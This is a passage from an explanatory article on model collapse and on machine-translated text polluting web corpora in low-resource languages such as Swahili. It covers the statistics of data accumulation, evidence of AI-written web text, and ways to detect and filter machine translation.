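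The same thing happens to the spread of a set of numbers. Take 100 samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 samples from the fit, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures spread around the samples' own average, which lies a little closer to them than the true average does. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* on average for *n* samples. After *t* fits, the expected variance is

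$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 samples, each fit keeps 99% of the variance, and 100 fits keep about 37%.

Shumailov and colleagues proved their version for a fit that corrects this bias by dividing by *n* − 1. The variance averaged over many runs then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up, while a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 fits.

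### What changes if the old data stays

In that example, each generation throws away everything that came before it. Web archives don't work like this, since old pages usually stay in the collection when new ones arrive. If every generation's samples go into one pool, and each fit uses the whole pool, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

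The loss at each fit now shrinks quickly: 1/*n*, then a quarter of that, then a ninth. These losses add up to about π²/6 (1.64) divided by *n*, however long the process runs. The variance left after 100 fits is:

| Samples added per generation | Only the newest samples kept | All samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 84% |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of result to a wide range of statistical models.

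In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with machine-written text and adding that text to the existing data, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained a model on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had it write a new set of the same size, and trained a fresh model. Each generation predicted the test stories less well when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later generations did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data does not explain this, because performance still fell, though more slowly, when the researchers used only machine-written text and increased the amount to match.

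"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" proves that the error of linear models stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate across generations. Earlier researchers had shown that it grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. In image models, however, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces kept major features but lost details such as glasses.

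Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping a little original data helps. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, and trained the next generation on those. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text for each round of training.

Researchers still disagree about how much danger remains, partly because they define collapse differently. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications. Some definitions require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all their old data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

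One of the eight definitions concerns how much a model gains from additional data, and it does not require repeated generations. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse, in which a model stops improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result as evidence that mixing in real data does not always prevent collapse. If the 0.1% result applied directly to language models, training on almost any web crawl in a low-resource language could cause this kind of collapse, since far more than 0.1% of the crawl is probably machine-translated.

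The Tamil and Swahili experiments suggest that findings about model collapse don't apply directly to translated text. Translated text improved those models, although it may have helped less than the same amount of native text would have. A limit on a model's eventual quality matters less to a developer who has too little native text to get near it.

### How machine translation differs

The situation Thompson and colleagues describe is not model collapse by the usual definition. A language model trained on old MT learns from a different kind of system, which did not learn from the language model's output. This is contamination, and it can do harm the first time, as the fluency results showed. But it gets worse with each generation only if the new model's output reaches a later training set.

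Translation also brings in content from outside the language, whereas a model that trains only on its own output can lose information but not gain any. A Swahili corpus full of pages translated from English might have too much about boating and too little about Tanzania, but its range of subjects wouldn't narrow towards a single subject. The exception would be if the English pages were AI-written, a possibility Moody raised.

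The words and grammar, however, can come only from the Swahili that the MT system has learned. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, reviews experiments in which MT systems favoured common words and forms over rare ones. When translating the English "president" into French, systems chose the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. MT output also tends to follow the source's sentence structure more closely than human translation does. Early collapse involves these kinds of loss, and a language that marks much of its grammar with word endings has many rare forms that could disappear.

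The clearest way a true loop could form is through the MT systems. They learn from bitext, much of it from the web, and in low-resource languages much of that bitext is probably the output of earlier MT systems. A new system would then learn to imitate the old ones, and site owners would publish its translations for the next system to learn from. Thompson and colleagues don't describe this cycle, but they say their findings partly explain why MT is difficult in low-resource languages and why removing bad sentence pairs helps.

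The way researchers collect bitext may strengthen the loop. LASER, the model that found the sentence pairs in Thompson and colleagues' corpus, is based on a small MT model. When they compared professional translations with the output of five commercial systems, LASER scored the machine output as closer to the source in all seven translation directions they tested, by about 2.8% on average. Those directions were all between widely used languages, so the size of the difference for Swahili or Xhosa is unknown. If it is similar, a machine-translated pair is slightly more likely than a human-translated one to enter the next training set.

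However, learning from machine-made bitext doesn't always make an MT system worse. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on bitext produced by language models improved one family of MT systems in five of seven languages. The exceptions were Macedonian and Ukrainian, which had the most real bitext. The largest gains came in the languages with the noisiest synthetic data, presumably because those systems had so little to learn from before. This was only one round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen over repeated rounds.

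### Languages with little native text

The reassuring results about accumulation depend on keeping the original data in the mix, and small languages have less original data. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text, and that many features of low-resource languages are already rare in the data and so are the first to disappear. They base this argument on existing theory and experiments and did not run a new test on low-resource languages. They call for research on how collapse would differ between communities.

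The table above gives some support to their argument. With 10 samples per generation instead of 100, accumulation keeps 84% of the variance instead of 98%. This loss is modest, and real corpora hold millions of sentences even in small languages, so the loss of rare forms is a greater concern than the average spread of the text. A form that appears 10,000 times in English might have an equivalent that appears only twice in a small language. Corpus size matters more with replacement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a lower bound on collapse that depends on *T*²/*n*, where *T* is the number of generations and *n* the sample size. A corpus one hundredth as large would reach the same bound in a tenth as many generations. Keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

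The ratio of machine-made to native text also matters. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that models avoid total collapse if every generation trains on enough real data. But as the amount of synthetic data grows, the model's output moves further from the original distribution, even though its spread stays about the same. The output is guaranteed to stay close only if the amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. Low-resource languages may have more synthetic text than real text. The translated corpus that Idahl and colleagues released holds about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, and in the smallest of these it is more than ten times as large as the biggest comparable collection of web text. Developers can identify this text as translated unless someone republishes it without a label.

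MT also makes systematic mistakes, which the bell-curve example leaves out. Suppose every system shifts its output by the same amount, *b*, from the average of its training data. If developers keep only the newest output, the total shift after 100 rounds is 100*b*. If they keep everything, and each round adds as much text as people had originally written, the shift is

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{101}\right)\approx 4.2\,b$$

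Accumulation helps a lot here, but the shift never stops growing, and much of it comes early. If the first round of MT adds a tenth as much text as people had written, as might happen in a large language, it moves the average by only 0.09*b*. If it adds ten times as much, it moves the average by 0.91*b*. In a small language, most of the damage could therefore happen in a single round, before there is any loop.

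Accumulation also preserves whatever was in the collection at the start. A developer who keeps an old Swahili crawl to protect against newer machine-made text also keeps the old machine translations in it.

### Evidence of a loop

The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows how machine output can enter a source that developers trust. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but over two decades only one or two of them contributed to the site. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee explained the decision to close the site. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

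Bad Wikipedia articles can do disproportionate damage. Thompson and colleagues note that developers often repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data because they consider it high quality. In a language with little other text, a few careless contributors could supply a large part of a model's training data. The Greenlandic case shows people publishing machine output where developers are likely to collect it, but it doesn't show a later system getting worse as a result.

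AI-written text has also spread quickly across the wider web. Bestvater and colleagues analysed 490,000 pages dating back to January 2021. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages overall, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Their detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the later figures.

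Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached a similar estimate using pages from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, which fits the worry about lost variety. But the researchers found no significant link between the spread of AI text and either factual errors or more uniform writing styles. They also say it is still unknown whether collapse requires a model to train on output from its own line of models, or would also happen with a mixture from many models. The AI text on the web is such a mixture, as is the MT that has built up there since the 1990s.

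These studies provide little evidence about low-resource languages. Bestvater and colleagues looked only at English, and since nearly 90% of websites are in ten languages, according to Wong, the situation in Swahili could be very different from an estimate for the whole web. Thompson and colleagues knew of no public corpus newer than theirs that would allow the same kind of count, so their study can't show whether the share of MT in these languages has grown since February 2020.

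## How can machine-translated text be detected and filtered out?

Researchers had mostly proposed MT detection for cleaning bitext. Thompson and colleagues suggest also using it on monolingual text in lower-resource languages. They call multi-way parallelism "a promising way to detect low quality, machine translated data", especially in those languages, and propose using it to filter both bitext and monolingual text. When Politico asked about the findings, Thompson declined to comment but pointed to this conclusion. The researchers released the code that builds their corpus but did not test a filter.

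### Counting languages

A parallelism filter would reuse the method used to build the corpus. To clean a Swahili crawl, a developer would run every sentence through a model like LASER, do the same for crawls in many other languages, and look for matches. Merging the matches into tuples would show how many languages each Swahili sentence appears in. The developer would then remove the sentences whose count reaches a chosen limit.

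Thompson and colleagues merged the sentence pairs in about a day on one large cloud server, but Schwenk's team had already mined those pairs. A developer with a new crawl would have to repeat the mining, even for languages the model will never use, because the number of translations counted for a Swahili sentence includes any found in French and Korean.

Filtering out sentences that appear in eight or more languages would remove 11.7% of the sentences in Thompson et al.'s corpus. Lowering the threshold to five languages would remove 27.4%, and lowering it to three would remove 57.1%. The evidence that the removed text is machine-translated is strongest at the threshold of eight. But even that threshold would remove much of the translated text in the ten lowest-resource languages, where sentences appear in 8.6 languages on average.

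Removing single sentences also works badly. It can delete lines like "Thank you for reading", which exist in dozens of languages and appear on pages that people wrote themselves, and it would keep any sentence on a machine-translated page that LASER failed to match. Judging whole pages would probably work better, for example by dropping a page if more than half its sentences reach the limit. Thompson's team could not study pages, because their source corpus holds only sentences and they knew of no public alternative. Some page-level data is now available. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, released 74 million aligned documents in 51 languages, including about 20,000 in Xhosa.

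Even a page-level filter would make some predictable mistakes. If someone machine-translates an English page only into Swahili, its sentences have a count of two, the same as a careful human translation. If the crawl missed the English page, the Swahili page looks like it was originally written in Swahili.

The filter also can't distinguish originals from their translations, so it removes both. This may do little harm in English, where many of the originals seem to be low-effort articles. But if a Kenyan newspaper publishes in Swahili and uses a plug-in to offer its site in twenty languages, the filter would remove the original Swahili reporting.

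The most serious mistake would be removing human translations that exist in many languages, above all scripture. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) found in *HPLT 3.0* that Bible sites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of their language datasets, and that African languages were especially affected. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found in *FineWeb2* that Bible and Wikipedia sites supplied more than half the documents in 1,320 of 1,868 language-script pairs. A strict parallelism filter could leave some of these collections almost empty. A list of exempt sites would prevent much of this, and there is little reason to run the filter on languages that no MT system supports.

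### LASER's preference for machine translation

LASER tends to score machine translations as closer to the source than human translations, by about 2.8 points on average, but the gap varies with the language pair. Thompson and colleagues found an average similarity of 78.8% for human translations from English to Japanese and 82.7% for machine translations. The gap was only 0.9 points from French to German.

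This tendency helps a parallelism filter, since LASER finds machine-translated matches more easily, but it is a problem for a developer choosing bitext by LASER score. If a sentence's neighbours have an average similarity of 0.76, a human translation with the average English–Japanese similarity gets a margin score of 0.788/0.76, or 1.04, and fails the usual cut-off of 1.06. A machine translation with the average similarity for that pair gets 1.09 and passes. Raising the cut-off to get cleaner bitext could therefore increase the share of MT in it.

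Quality estimation is another way to choose bitext, but it also needs testing on real web text. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) warns that a scorer can do well on a clean benchmark and still accept poor translations from the web. The paper does not test whether filtering with such scores improves a trained model.

### Traces in the page code

Many site owners translate their pages with a plug-in that can leave recognizable tags in the HTML. ParaCrawl's plug-in rules, which Thompson and colleagues mention, remove most of its scraped bitext in some low-resource languages. Burchell and colleagues use a similar rule for monolingual text, searching each page for tags and attributes that suggest MT before they extract the text.

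This method takes far less work than mining matches across dozens of languages, and it doesn't remove scripture unless the site uses a translation plug-in, so developers should probably try it first. But it has to run on the original HTML, so a developer who downloads a finished text corpus must go back to the crawl. The rule also has to distinguish a translated page from an original that offers a translation button, and it misses text that someone copied from a translation program and pasted into an ordinary page. Burchell and colleagues say they have done only limited filtering of machine-generated content in their corpus, because it is still difficult to detect.

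### Detecting MT from the text alone

When the HTML is gone and no version in another language can be found, a developer has only the wording to go on, but translated text does differ from native text. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained without any MT that still identified English MT as translated with 90% accuracy. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026), classifiers built on linguistic features did worse on short segments than on whole documents, and neural classifiers were more than 96% accurate on documents.

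These classifiers detect translation of any kind, so they could also remove good human translations. Yemanberhan and colleagues tried the harder task of telling human from machine translations without the source text. They trained two multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on human translations and the output of four openly available translation systems. They used 110,000 examples based on EU legislation for English and Spanish, but only 3,000 per language from the FLORES+ translation benchmark for Swahili and Afrikaans.

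The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of MT that a classifier flags and the share of human translations that it does not flag. Guessing would score 50%. The longer passages are consecutive sentences totaling up to 300 tokens.

| Test text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
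| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU law | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

The classifiers did little better than guessing on single English sentences from an unfamiliar subject. They did better on longer passages in every case but one, which is another reason to filter whole pages rather than single sentences.

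The classifiers also caught less MT from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, systems whose translations they had not been trained on. On longer passages, the share of MT they caught fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. XLM-R went from 99% to 93% on English medical text and from 81% to 71% on Spanish law. Yemanberhan and colleagues ran this test only in English and Spanish, so the Swahili and Afrikaans scores cover only systems included in the training data and may overstate how well the classifiers would work on the web.

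False alarms matter as much as misses if native text is scarce. On English medical sentences, mDeBERTa caught about 69% of the MT, but its balanced accuracy was 52%, so it must also have flagged about 65% of the human translations as MT. On longer passages it caught about 80% of the MT and still flagged nearly a third of the human translations. Native text may be easier to recognize than human translation because it has no translationese, but the researchers did not test this.

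Chatbots miss much machine-translated text. When given no examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized most human translations but caught only 14% to 30% of the English machine translations and 14% to 46% of the Swahili ones. Six labelled examples did not reliably help, and in Spanish they lowered the share of machine translations caught from almost 60% to about 35%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

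### Does better MT make detection harder?

Whether better machine translations are harder to detect depends on the detector. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the translations into three groups by quality. Chatbots given examples caught about 45% of the worst group and 16% of the best. On longer passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the worst group and 55% of the best, while XLM-R caught about the same share of each (82% and 83%). Good machine translation evidently still has features that some classifiers can find. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024) cites earlier work in which classifiers could even tell which system had produced a translation.

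When filtering training data for language models, a detector that misses mainly the good translations may be acceptable, since better translations in earlier experiments also tended to produce more fluent models. The old, bad machine translation on the web matters more and ought to be easier to catch, but the four translation systems in the classifiers' training data were all recent neural ones. The researchers did not include any rule-based or statistical systems, so a program of either kind from 2008 would be another unfamiliar system for the classifiers.

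### What recent corpora do

Most recent multilingual corpora are filtered for general quality, not for MT in particular. Penedo and colleagues check a document's language, remove near-duplicates, and drop text with too much repetition or too few of the language's common words. For many low-resource languages, they also require words that are rare in other languages, because text from a larger, related language often gets in by mistake. Models trained on the resulting corpus beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. But a machine-translated Swahili page has Swahili words in ordinary proportions and could easily pass all these tests.

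*Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) built a Thai corpus using general filters, adapting English rules to Thai and adding filters for gambling and adult content. This cut 202 million crawled documents to 25 million. The researchers trained a small model on 10 billion tokens from each filtering stage. Its average score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 7.0 with the raw crawl to 17.8 with the fully filtered text, and the quality rules accounted for most of the gain. Applying the same filters to the Thai part of FineWeb2 halved it and raised the SEA-HELM score from 11.3 to 15.7, though the score on a second set of Thai tests barely changed (2.55 to 2.49). Some of the discarded text was presumably MT, but the researchers did not measure how much.

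AfirkaLLM, a project at the University of Pretoria, has far less text. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes removing about 9 million short documents and 1 million exact duplicates from a collection of 26.6 million, but mentions no filter for MT. For pages from a recent crawl, the team also required two language detectors to agree. The collection draws on FineWeb2 and HPLT, so it may contain MT from FineWeb2 but have some protection against it in the text from HPLT.

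HPLT does target MT. Besides the HTML rule, Burchell and colleagues used a classifier to label documents by type, and one of its labels is "Machine Translated". The classifier gave 3.3% of the English documents this label and no other. *Register Always Matters* (2025) reports 306 billion tokens of English text with the MT label. The classifier's average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 77% over all document types in the five languages it was trained on and 66% in eleven others. Its labels are therefore rough, especially in small languages.

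For the next version, Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages check samples for "unnatural" text, which included very obvious MT as well as word lists and boilerplate. In Yoruba, the only African language they checked, they estimated that 0 to 5% was unnatural. This is reassuring about one cleaned corpus, but it is weak evidence about the raw web, and fluent MT would not have counted. The judgments also varied widely, with one Czech reader marking 34% of documents as unnatural and another marking 1%.

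None of these projects compared models trained with and without the text that an MT filter removed. The Thai results show that filtering can help a lot, but they don't show how much of that benefit would come from removing MT.

### The cost of throwing text away

Filtering is safer in a language with plenty of text. The Thai crawl still held 38.6 billion tokens after all its cuts, more than enough for the test models. By contrast, the whole AfirkaLLM collection has 18.6 billion tokens across 256 languages, and 173 of those languages have fewer than a million tokens each.

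Suppose a Swahili crawl has 10 million pages and a classifier correctly labels 75% of both native and machine-translated (MT) pages, roughly the accuracy in the table. If half the pages are MT, the filter removes 3.75 million of them along with 1.25 million native pages. The share of MT falls from 50% to 25%, which may be worth the loss. If only a tenth of the pages are MT, the filter removes 750,000 of them and 2.25 million native pages, or three native pages for every MT page. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how much of a crawl is MT before deciding whether to filter it. Native speakers could estimate this from a few hundred random pages.

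Removing text can help even when a language has little of it. In their Swahili experiments, Penedo and colleagues got the best results after dropping almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili, the ones whose language was least certain. In Spanish, Oepen and colleagues found that training on the lowest-scoring documents clearly hurt performance, but training on only the highest-scoring ones was not clearly better than training on a random sample, possibly because the text was less varied. Filters can also fail badly in a new language. According to Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models*, removing repeated sentences and paragraphs deleted almost all of the Thai team's data, because Thai doesn't mark sentence boundaries as English does.

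Developers can limit the damage by deleting a page only when two signals agree, such as a high language count and a classifier's label, or by keeping doubtful text but using it less. Penedo and colleagues do something similar with duplicates. They repeat a document up to ten times in training, depending on how often their filters reject documents with a similar number of copies, and this generally improved their models. A developer could likewise repeat native pages and use suspected MT only once, though Penedo and colleagues did not try this.

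Labelling is even safer because it is reversible. HPLT gives the classifier's certainty with each label, so developers can choose their own cut-off. They could also train on the labelled MT first and the rest afterwards, the order that worked best in the Indonesian and Tamil experiments. A native page mislabelled as MT would then be used too early in training, but it would not be lost. Developers who translate text themselves, as Wang and colleagues did, don't need a detector for that text.

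The other option is to find more native text, some of which is already in the archives under the wrong language. Data Science for Social Impact reports that automatic labeling had marked Hausa pages as Arabic and Chichewa posts as English. The team also recruited 85 people in 19 countries, who suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for Common Crawl. The next crawl gained 343,000 African-language pages, and the number of pages in Setswana almost quadrupled.

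New pages need checking too. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled the national web domains of South Slavic countries again after two years and found mostly new text. But when they checked the largest sites by hand, they found that machine-generated sites now supplied a significant part of that text.
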